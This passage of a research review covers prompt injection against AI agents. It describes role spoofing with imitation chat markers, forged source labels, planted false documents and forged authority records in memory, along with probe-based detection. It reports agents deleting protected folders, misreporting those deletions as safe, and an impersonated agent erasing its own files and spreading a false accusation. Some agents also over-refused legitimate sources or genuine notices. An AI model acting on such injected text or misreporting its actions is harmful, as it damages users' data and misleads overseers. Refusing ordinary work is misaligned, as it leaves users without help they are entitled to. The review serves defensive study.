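In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, it lowered success by only 8 points, because the model still detected the imitation from its text while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points.

A standard tokenizer setting does this splitting, but only for tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found that the setting left the markers around tool output unprotected in 255 of them. An attacker can also search for ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to those of the special ones, and this search succeeded in three of the four families.

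Edelman and colleagues tested attacks that can be attempted even when the tokenizer works correctly. The attacks combined imitation markers, made entirely of ordinary tokens, with text that sounded like a user. The team used the office tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle emails, calendars and files, with more than 100 pairs of user and attacker tasks per model.

Some of the attackers' tasks are so suspicious that a model might refuse them from anyone, such as forwarding a security code and then deleting the email. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the real user asked for the same task. Dividing the success rate of the injection by that of the control shows how well the impostor passed for the user:

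| Model | Injected rate as a share of the user's rate | Carried out when injected | Carried out when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Attacks succeeded much less often against Claude Opus 5 than against GPT-5.4 because, as the control shows, Claude Opus 5 was more reluctant to do these tasks for anyone. It treated the impostor's requests much like the user's. (A ratio slightly above 100% is within the margin of error.) In a second set of tests, the researchers drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool, so that neither was more suspicious. The attacks succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five models and 72.5% of the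 time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These tests gave the attacker an advantage, since the injected text reached the model unfiltered. Many tools "escape" outside text by replacing characters such as line breaks and quotation marks with codes, so that the text looks less like part of the conversation's structure. AgentDojo normally does this with the YAML format. With YAML, the attack failed against Claude Opus 5 but had a ratio of 86.6% against GPT-5.4. With JSON, another common format, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 83.6% for Opus 5 and 82.6% for GPT-5.4. Escaping can therefore stop an attack, depending on the format and the model.

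Ratios like these measure only impersonation. For the overall risk of prompt injection, Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 test in which a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. They expect people who adapt their attacks to succeed more often. They also report that leading laboratories now test mainly against attacks that adapt to the model, because models had learned to catch the ones in fixed benchmarks.

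### Training against one cue at a time

Edelman and colleagues devised a test called "Who Said What" to find out which cue fools which model. They show a model a conversation, pick a short passage from it and ask whether the message containing that passage was a tool result. In one version, they put the contents of several real messages into a single message, so the content suggests the wrong sender but there are no imitation markers. In the other, they fill all messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the sender, and add imitation markers.

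Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by content but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than by markers. The results depended on the exact wording of the question, so they are weak evidence about how a model behaves in other situations. Still, they help explain why attacks that combine both cues are so effective.

The researchers then trained a two-layer toy model to see how such differences arise. In its artificial conversations, users and tools drew on the same vocabulary but with different word frequencies, and the correct reply depended on who had just spoken. Training had three stages:

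- In the first, 90% of the conversations had no boundaries at all and 10% had boundaries made of ordinary tokens, to represent the mixture of text that language models first learn from.
- In the second, every conversation had real special tokens.
- In the third, half of the conversations also contained a message with the wrong speaker's kind of content, and the model learned to reply according to the true role.

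After the second stage, the model identified the speaker by content. Imitation boundaries did not affect it, but user-like text in a tool message fooled it. The third stage corrected that error, but the model then relied on imitation boundaries as much as real ones. An attack that combined user-like text with imitation boundaries worked both before and after the third stage. The model's attention also shifted from nearby content to the most recent role name that seemed to open a message. The third stage had made boundaries more useful to the model, but nothing in it distinguished real boundaries from imitations.

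The same thing happened in a full-sized model. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers. They then tested both on attacks they had kept out of training. The table shows how often each version named the right sender:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
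|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked almost perfectly against new attacks of the kind it covered but hardly at all against the other kind. A developer who tests only with text that sounds like a user could therefore conclude that the problem was solved. Training on both kinds of attack might work better, but Edelman and colleagues warn that adding special cases doesn't guarantee that the model learns the correct rule.

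### Comparing the inferred role with the true one

The software that runs a language model records each passage's true role, so the operator can check whether the model has inferred a different one. Someone judging whether an essay is machine-written has no such record.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model whether a passage came from the user. This caught every injection in their test with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. When they added an instruction to the injected text telling the model how to answer such questions, detection fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

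They next trained probes like those of Ye and colleagues, but on whole conversations instead of single messages. The conversations consisted of random tokens in correctly labelled messages, so the probes couldn't learn to rely on wording. The system flags a tool result if any token in it scores too much like something other than tool output. Using the highest score instead of the average keeps an attacker from hiding a short injection in a long harmless page.

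For both models, the probes could catch more than 99% of the injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, without flagging any clean text. They did better than probes trained on real examples of injections, and they caught the attacks that had defeated direct questioning. The clean text came from about 2,150 conversations, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 700 conversations.

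Only whoever runs the model can use such a probe, because it needs access to the model's internal state. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses probes to flag injected instructions in Claude Opus 5. An attacker who could revise a text until the probe missed it would be a harder test than the fixed attacks in this study.

The probe also detects only role spoofing. A web page can contain false information, or a request that the model correctly treats as tool output and follows anyway. In both cases the inferred role matches the true one, so the probe has no mismatch to flag.

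## How a source label changes a model's judgment of the same text

A model that recognises a passage as outside material still has to decide how far to believe it. Web pages, papers and messages from other agents usually come with a label that names an author, an institution or a qualification. In most systems the label is ordinary text, so whoever wrote the passage could have written the label too, and the model normally has no way to check it.

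### Changing only the label

To measure what a label does, researchers give a model the same text several times and change only the stated source. The effect of the label is

average score with the label − average score without it

where both averages cover the same texts. Differences in quality between the texts cancel out, so whatever remains comes from the label. The method suits models better than people. An employer who received one CV under two names would notice, but a model that starts each session without memory cannot.

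Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, applied the method to political and health topics. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and the status of Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the US, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

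Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6.18 points. On international politics, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok 2's by 14.22 and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51, which was not statistically significant.

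The label's effect could be large. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was described as "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The model therefore used the label mainly to judge what the author ought to say, rather than how well informed the author might be. The direction of the effect also depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, the model agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

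Labels naming the model doing the rating as the author had smaller effects. With these labels, three of the four models agreed less with statements, whether or not they had written them, and o3-mini agreed slightly more. These figures describe an older generation of models.

### Famous and obscure universities

Labels can also affect decisions about people's work. In *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as a journal editor and as a reviewer for ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They combined each paper with 40 invented author names and four real universities, of which two were famous (Harvard and Stanford) and two were little-known public universities in the same states. They ran each combination 50 times with each of five prompts and added some runs without an author, collecting 402,500 responses in total.

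The model could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data included earlier versions and press coverage. The researchers therefore first reworded titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Naming any author lowered the rate at which the reviewer recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Papers from the little-known universities received lower quality scores in every field. At the editor stage, this difference remained statistically significant after correction for testing many effects. The effects of prestige on rejection were smaller and mostly did not remain significant. Women fared worse relative to men at the little-known universities than at the famous ones, in both reviewer scores and rejection rates.

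The large number of responses makes the estimates precise for these ten papers and four universities, but other papers, universities or models might give different results. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models reviewing machine-learning papers, which also found an advantage for highly ranked institutions. Some biases barely showed in those models' ratings but were visible in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating, so an audit that looks only at final scores may miss them.

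### Which source wins when facts conflict

A model that searches for information often finds two sources that disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built 7,440 such conflicts about fictional people, places and products. Each consisted of two tables that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and 13 open models had to choose between the two versions. The sources were fictional too, so the models had no memories of a real newspaper or agency to draw on. The measure was

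source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources)

For example, if a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 0.2. The researchers presented every conflict in both orders because models also tend to favour answers in a particular position.

All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users lower. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age and gender had only weak effects. When given the option to say that the question couldn't be answered, most models still chose one of the two facts in most cases, although nothing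 in the material showed which was correct.

Repeating a less credible source's version could make models prefer it to a more credible source's version, even though the repetition added no evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

### False documents in research agents

In these experiments the models were given only a label to identify the source. A "deep research" agent can investigate further, because it plans a series of searches and reads the results before writing a long report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects it from being fooled. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents were attributed to institutions of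 high, medium or low authority and written as scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The researchers added them to the material the agents could retrieve and counted how many final reports adopted the false conclusion.

The researchers tested two open-source agent programs, each with three language models. Without false documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one false document, 54.7% did. The rate rose only slightly with two to five, to between 58% and 61%. The table shows the effects of authority and style with three documents per task, and includes results for Google's Gemini Deep Research, a closed system.

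| Claimed authority and style | Average of the six open configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open systems, the style of a paper instead of a post made a difference of 23.5 percentage points, and high instead of low authority made a difference of 14.8. For Gemini, authority made the larger difference, at 46 points compared with 26 for style, so it is too early to say that style generally matters more.

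This comparison is also less clean than the other experiments because the papers and posts had different text. A paper has room for methods and results that a short post leaves out, so some of the 23.5 points may reflect content. But both the format and the content are easy to produce. A language model wrote the papers as easily as the posts, so a scholarly format no longer shows that anyone did the research, much as a tailored job application no longer shows effort.

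Timing mattered more than either sign. When the documents were there from the start, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that still has searches to do may find something that contradicts the document. Telling one of the open programs to verify its evidence lowered its rates of adopting the false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report brought them to 20–58%, but that agent searched the same contaminated material and could also be misled.

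Other agents were much harder to fool. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular product or service. A single page with forged institutional authority among the search results succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini and 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Several pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded more often, in 24.8% of cases on average and 72.7% for Gemini 3 Flash.

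The lower rates may be partly due to the task, because these agents saw genuine pages about competing products next to the false one, whereas the web may contain nothing that directly refutes an invented research finding. Adding different sources helped the attacker in this test, but repeating the same source did not. The agents therefore appear to have counted sources without being able to tell whether they were independent.

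Resistance in one setting didn't carry over to another. In a smaller test, the agents had to decide whether to install agent add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons backed by false agreement in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead rejected a legitimate platform in 8 of 10 cases without any attack. Chen and colleagues therefore treat wrongly rejecting good sources as a separate failure.

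### Labels on other agents

Agents increasingly read each other's answers, and these can carry labels as well. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions on science, logic and the lengths of lines. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new session, together with the answers of seven other participants, all giving the same wrong letter. The researchers had scripted these answers, so no other model was involved. They measured

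conformity rate = trials in which the model adopted the wrong answer / trials on questions it had solved alone

Without labels, the rate was 13.3%. The researchers then labelled the participants. In one version, they assigned the model to a "blue" group and described the others as blue or green. In another, they described the others as systems with or without safety training or a safety audit.

| Label | Wrong majority has the label | Wrong majority lacks it |
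|---|---|---|
| The model's own group colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Safety credential, with the model's own status unstated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Safety credential, with the model described as having it too | 23.5% | about 3% |

Of the rise from 13.3% to 23.5%, the credential alone accounts for 6.3 percentage points. Telling the model that it belonged to the same certified group added the other 3.9, close to the 3.1 points that a shared colour added by itself. The credential was only a sentence in the prompt that any participant could have supplied.

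Asking the models to reason before answering cut the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group membership. Soffer and colleagues did not repeat the credential test with reasoning, so it is unclear how much reasoning would reduce the effect of credentials. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to point the other way, since a title mattered less than a record of being right. The researchers showed three small open models a question, the model's own earlier answer and one other agent's argument for a different answer. They described the agent as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and its track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. They then measured

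m = log P(the other agent's answer) − log P(the model's earlier answer)

A change in m translates directly into odds. If m rises by 0.56, the odds of the other agent's answer against the model's own are e^0.56 = 1.75 times as high. The table gives the average changes in this form:

| Model | Strong record instead of poor | Professor instead of ordinary person | Professor with a poor record instead of no description |
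|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | × 1.75 | × 1.08 | × 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | × 2.40 | × 1.01 | × 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | × 6.72 | × 2.21 | × 0.38 |

Track record outweighed status in every model, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description.

The two studies measured different things. In Soffer and colleagues' conformity study, participants gave only the letter of their answer, so the model had just the number of votes and the label to go on. The study compared a safety credential with no label and counted how often the model changed its answer. In Batra and colleagues' study, the agent argued for its answer, and in a separate test the argument influenced Qwen about twice as much as the answer alone. This study compared two descriptions with each other and measured shifts in probability, many of them probably too small to change an answer. A credential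 can therefore have a strong effect when the model knows little else about a source, and still matter less than a track record when both are present.

A track record, if true, is more sensible to rely on than credentials. But in this experiment the record was also just a sentence in the prompt, and an impostor can claim a good record as easily as a professorship.

### When deferring to a source makes sense

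Much of this behaviour is defensible, because a careful reader also trusts a statistics office more than an anonymous account.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. Texts from a certain agency are right 90% of the time, and texts without a source are right 60% of the time. A text supporting answer A then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 if it comes from the agency and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if it has no source, so ignoring the label would discard useful evidence.

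Now suppose that a share f of the texts bearing the agency's name are forgeries, which always support the wrong answer. The likelihood ratio of a text with the agency's name becomes

0.9(1 − f) / (0.1(1 − f) + f)

If a third of these texts are forged, the ratio is 1.5, and the agency's name adds nothing. If half are forged, the ratio is 0.82, so the text is weak evidence against its own conclusion. A model that learned the name's value from honest texts would still treat the ratio as 9. The ranking that Schuster and colleagues found is therefore reasonable for text that really comes from government agencies and newspapers, but it is a mistake to apply it to a name that anyone could have typed.

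Following a majority can also be rational. If seven participants answer a two-option question independently and each is right 60% of the time, their unanimous agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁷, or about 17, which could justify abandoning an answer the model wasn't sure of. The group colours carried no information about accuracy, so this reasoning doesn't justify their effect.

The effect of a dissenter is also hard to justify. In one of Soffer and colleagues' tests, a participant without the credential gave the correct answer while the other six, all with the credential, gave the wrong one. Conformity rose from 23.5% to 35.8%, even though the wrong answer had one fewer vote. That increase would make sense only if an uncredentialed participant's support for an answer were evidence against it. The credential, a safety certificate, is in any case weak evidence that a participant is good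 at science questions.

For such systems, Soffer and colleagues recommend that every agent commit to an answer before seeing the others' answers. Labels then can't influence the first judgment, and a count of those first answers measures independent opinions.

### Evidence and prejudice

Prejudice is a different problem from spoofing, because it can do harm even when every label is true. The peer-review case is less clear-cut than it looks. A reviewer can't judge a paper's quality perfectly, so a purely statistical estimate would combine the reading with what is known about the source:

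estimate = w × quality judged from the text + (1 − w) × average quality for the source

Suppose a model estimates a paper's quality by giving a weight w of 0.9 to the score the text seems to deserve and 0.1 to the average score of papers from the same university. If the text seems worth 85 points, the estimate is 84.5 for a university that averages 80 and 82.5 for one that averages 60. The two-point gap comes from uncertainty about the paper and correct information about the universities. If the text shows everything that matters, w is 1 and the gap should be zero.

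A small prestige effect therefore does not prove prejudice by itself. It is prejudice if the label adds no information about quality beyond what is in the text, or if the model's picture of the source is false. Howell and colleagues found signs of a false picture when they had an OpenAI model invent CVs for the same authors. The CVs differed greatly between famous and little-known universities, and the relationship between prestige and tenure was the reverse of the one in national figures.

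Even an accurate average may be inappropriate to use in peer review, which is supposed to apply the same criteria to every paper. A journal that wants this can remove the names before the model reads the paper. The effect of nationality in Germani and Spitale's experiment is more clearly unjustified. Their models were given the full statement, so uncertainty about its content cannot reasonably explain a drop in agreement from 85% to 0% because of the author's nationality.

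### Distrusting a notice and acting on it anyway

A model's stated opinion of a source can differ from how it uses the source. When Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons. In the deep-research study, five models had classified every false document as misleading beforehand. Three of those models later ran the open-source agents and adopted the false conclusions.

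Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, measured this gap in models' actions. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments, and 117 concerned practical matters such as a changed time or place. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

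| Model | Acted on false notices, no rating asked | Acted on false notices, rating asked first | Acted on false notices it had rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

Four of the five models acted more often on notices they had rated as more credible, but models still often acted on notices they had rated low. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for a password or payment, yet acted on 48% of the false practical notices, which it had rated 1.70 for credibility on average. It seems to have responded more to the kind of action requested than to its own assessment of the notice.

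Two experiments help explain the gap. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Changing the user's request reduced them much more. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Among notices rated 3 or lower, the rate fell from 67% to 27%.

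So the models were mostly obeying the user, as developers train them to do. A direct request may also be some evidence that the notice is genuine, because users often know more about their organisation than the model does. A model with doubts could still ask before paying. The study did not record whether models warned the user while carrying out the action, so it may make some of them look more careless than they were. The ratings are also only what the models wrote when asked, and may not reflect any internal assessment that guides their actions.

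Warning the five models about false notices reduced harmful actions in four of them, but it could also stop them from doing legitimate work. With the warning, the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine notices it acted on also fell, from 89% to 48%. Much of the improvement therefore came from acting on fewer notices of either kind.

Asking for a rating first is a mild defence. When the models weren't asked for one, they acted on false notices 15 percentage points more often on average. The difference was 27 points for passwords and payments and 7 for practical matters. A test that always asks for a rating will therefore make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use, where nobody asks for one.

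Training also worked better when a model was first asked for a rating. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models to refuse false notices and carry out genuine ones, then tested them on 204 attacks adapted from real scam messages and fact-checked claims. With the rating, training cut the rate of harmful actions from 77.5% to 27.3% for Llama and from 86.8% to 15.5% for Gemma 2 9B. Without it, the rate fell only from 92.2% to 70.9% for Llama and from 93.6% to 43.8% for Gemma, and Llama's results varied widely between training runs.

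## AI agents that obey a claimed identity

In Kanaan and colleagues' tests, false notices reached the agent through a genuine user. Many agents also read email and chat messages from anyone who can contact them, so an impostor can write to the agent and claim to be its owner. This differs from role spoofing because the agent is wrong about which person wrote the message, not which role it came from.

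### The same display name in two channels

Ash, the Discord agent that deleted its own files, had already refused the same impostor once. Shapira and colleagues ran Ash on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a command line. Ash's memory and operating instructions were text files that it could edit. Its owner was a researcher called Chris.

Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives every account a number that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the new "Chris" had the account number of the person it had just refused.

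The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the false name. Ash had neither the earlier messages nor its own suspicions about the sender in that channel, so it had nothing to compare the account number with. It relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and personality. It also agreed to shut down and accepted a new name.

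Even the first refusal was weaker than it looks. Ash could tell from the account number that this "Chris" was the person it had just turned away, but could not tell from it which account belonged to the real Chris. An impostor using a new account with no history in the channel might have succeeded there too.

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's account number to the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in any Discord channel. An outsider can't choose an account number, so it works like a credential as long as nobody takes over the account. The check covers only Discord, so an agent that also reads email needs another one for email. Because Ash could edit its own instructions, the number would also have to be stored where Ash couldn't change it.

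Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. A later test showed that the attack can also harm other people. A researcher again posed as Chris and told Ash that a person, identified by an invented name, was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

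### A correct refusal based on a circular check

Two other agents in the study, Doug and Mira, resisted a more elaborate deception. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher called Andy. A colleague emailed them from his own address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. He asked the agents to ignore the impostor while he recovered the accounts.

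Both agents refused. Mira pointed out that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked her to distrust established contacts, all common signs of manipulation. The agents then looked for confirmation on Discord, and when Andy replied from his usual account that he was still himself, they treated this as proof.

The conclusion was right, but the reply was not evidence for it. The real Andy and an impostor who controlled his account would both confirm his identity, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The agents also congratulated each other on spotting the deception, but their agreement added no independent evidence because both relied on the same Discord account.

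Refusing was still reasonable, because such a message is more likely to come from an impostor than from an owner who has lost two accounts at once. Because that judgment rests on prior odds, the agents would have reached the same conclusion even if Andy's accounts really had been stolen.

When the researcher offered a photograph or answers to personal questions, Doug objected that the sender would control that evidence. The objection was sound, but it left a genuine owner with no way to regain control. A better check would use something Andy had set up in advance that didn't depend on either account, such as a security key. Until then, the agents could have declined risky instructions from both claimants. Shapira and colleagues found that neither agent seriously considered that the warning might be true.

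### Three attack rates from the same trials

Measuring how often a false claim works takes many more trials and a clear definition of success. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), published in August and heavily revised in October, is such a study. The agents managed files and could call a simulated tool that deletes folders. Each agent's memory held a genuine record with an instruction to preserve a project folder and a forged record with a claim of authority to order a cleanup. The system message told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion.

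Leong tested 50 different forged records on 29 models, ten times each, and obtained 14,294 valid trials. The result depends on which deletions count as harmful:

| Deletions counted | Average across models | 95% interval | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only calls that name the project folder | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% | 4 of 29 |
| Also calls that name a folder containing it | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% | 13 of 29 |
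| Any call to the deletion tool | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% | 16 of 29 |

The project folder was inside a larger workspace folder. None of the 50 records named a folder to delete, so the model had to choose one and usually chose the whole workspace. On a real computer, deleting the workspace would normally delete the project too, but the first rule counts it as harmless because the call doesn't contain the project's full path.

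In 164 trials the model named the project folder. In another 1,659 it named a folder containing the project, or no specific folder, which Leong interpreted as meaning the whole workspace. It tried to delete something else in 1,028 trials and deleted nothing in 11,443. The first rule counted only the 164 trials in which the model named the project folder itself, so it missed 91% of the calls that covered the protected folder. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0% under the first rule and 41.4% under the second.

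The second rule's figure, 12.9%, is the most useful of the three because that rule describes the harm the preservation record was meant to prevent better than the first does. The third rule gives an upper limit, since it also counts the deletion of temporary files elsewhere. However, Leong chose the first rule before collecting the data and the second after seeing them, which normally favours the first, because a researcher who chooses a rule afterwards can pick one that gives a striking result. The tool was also simulated, and Leong chose the models for their availability.

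The agents' reports would not have helped an owner notice the damage. Two language models judged the reports from the trials that only the second rule counted. In 94% of those trials, the agent reported deleting the workspace, a parent folder or all files. In 62%, it reported a deletion but also said or implied that the protected folder was safe.

A separate experiment used one fixed forged record on 45 models, and the vulnerable ones obeyed it in 40% to 100% of trials. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. This record named the project folder, so the model didn't have to choose a target, and in the files Leong could recheck, all three counting rules gave the same result. The 40–100% range covers one effective wording and only the models it worked against, while the 12.9% figure averages 50 wordings over all 29 models, including eight that never deleted the protected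 folder.

Other conditions also changed the deletion rate. When the system message gave read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion, 15 models deleted files in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 deletions. This experiment also used new forged records, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the prohibition alone. Behaviour can also vary under the same model name. In one condition, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's servers and in 1 of 126 on another.

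### Whether the false authority made the difference

An agent that obeys someone falsely claiming to be an administrator might have obeyed the same request without the claim. As in the experiments with source labels, a test can measure the effect of the claim only by repeating the request without it.

In Leong's fixed record, GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 0% of trials when the instruction came without the false claim of authority, GPT-5.1 in 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62%. When the same instruction included the claim, all three deleted files in 100% of trials. The claim therefore raised the rate by 100 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

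In another control, the memory record was a casual request from a colleague who claimed no rank or authority and gave an ordinary reason for the deletion. The ten models tested each obeyed it in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six obeyed it more often than a forged record containing a claim of authority, including the two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, which had refused the forged record every time. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 84 of 150 trials after reading a maintenance note that contained no request.

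Obeying the casual request broke no rule, because the system message allowed deletion and this version had no preservation record. Besides lacking authority, the request differed from the forged record by giving a reason. The result still shows that many of these agents will act on requests they find in memory, and that an attacker may not need to pose as someone with authority.

Obvious claims of authority can make an attack less effective. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a forged record full of official-looking markers and urgent language. It obeyed a politely worded institutional notice in 80.7% of trials and a similar request with no claim of authority in 84.0%. The 3.3-point difference is within the margin of error, so the polite claim of authority had no measurable effect. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent also rejected more than 14 attempts to gain authority through fake system tags.

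False claims of authority had much more effect when they appeared to remove a restriction. Leong gave three models read-only access and had the user ask for a deletion. When the agent's memory contained a false record of a temporary increase in its permissions, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. An equally long record that gave a practical reason for the deletion, but didn't indicate any change in permissions, led to no attempts by any model.

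The same question applies to systems in which several agents divide up a task. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested such systems in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. In their impersonation attack, a phrase added to a harmful request attributed it to a trusted figure, such as an administrator. They also tested direct prompt injection, which adds a harmful instruction to the user's request. The table averages their results over ten models, with 50 attacks of each kind per model, for three ways of organising the agents:

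| How the agents work together | Impersonation | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agent assigns the work | 78% | 82% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 80% | 79% |
| Each agent chooses who goes next | 82% | 68% |

Kavathekar and colleagues say impersonation worked largely because agents prioritize apparent authorities. They may be right, but their main results don't include the same harmful requests without the added phrase. The two attacks used different requests and tools, and they worked about equally well in two of the three arrangements. So the agents may have complied with harmful requests no matter who seemed to be asking. Most of the models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also several generations old.

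### Doubt, and what Leong withdrew

The first version of Leong's study made a more striking claim about GPT-4.1-mini. When the researcher asked the model to examine the forged record before acting, it appeared to detect the false authority in 98.7% of trials and to delete the files in 99.3%. These results suggested that the model obeyed despite detecting the deception.

The revision withdrew that interpretation. The original scoring searched each response for words such as "fabricated", but the instruction contained such words, and the model mostly repeated them to say that it saw no sign of fabrication. When Leong repeated the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 150 trials, and the word search again counted all 150 responses as detection. Two judge models that read the full responses did not agree on any case of detection.

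A new experiment with ten models found that models do express doubt openly and then obey, but rarely. The models deleted files in 509 of 3,000 trials after an instruction to examine the record, and in 25 of those both judges found that the model had also expressed doubt. Kavathekar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent said a request to delete all quiz records was potentially malicious and then deleted them.

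Asking a model for an examination first can still be a useful defence. With that instruction, seven of the ten models in the repeated experiment deleted no files, including GPT-5.4, which deleted files in every trial without it. But the wording matters a great deal. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials under one version of the instruction and in all 150 under another, which listed signs to look for and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. A model's stated suspicion isn't reliable evidence of a forgery either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also expressed suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

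Leong also withdrew statements that the affected companies had received advance notice and that the code and data were public. The revised version does not include the code or data, so other researchers can't yet recheck its counts. An AI system acting as an auditor recomputed many of the counts from the stored logs but could not find logs for some older results.

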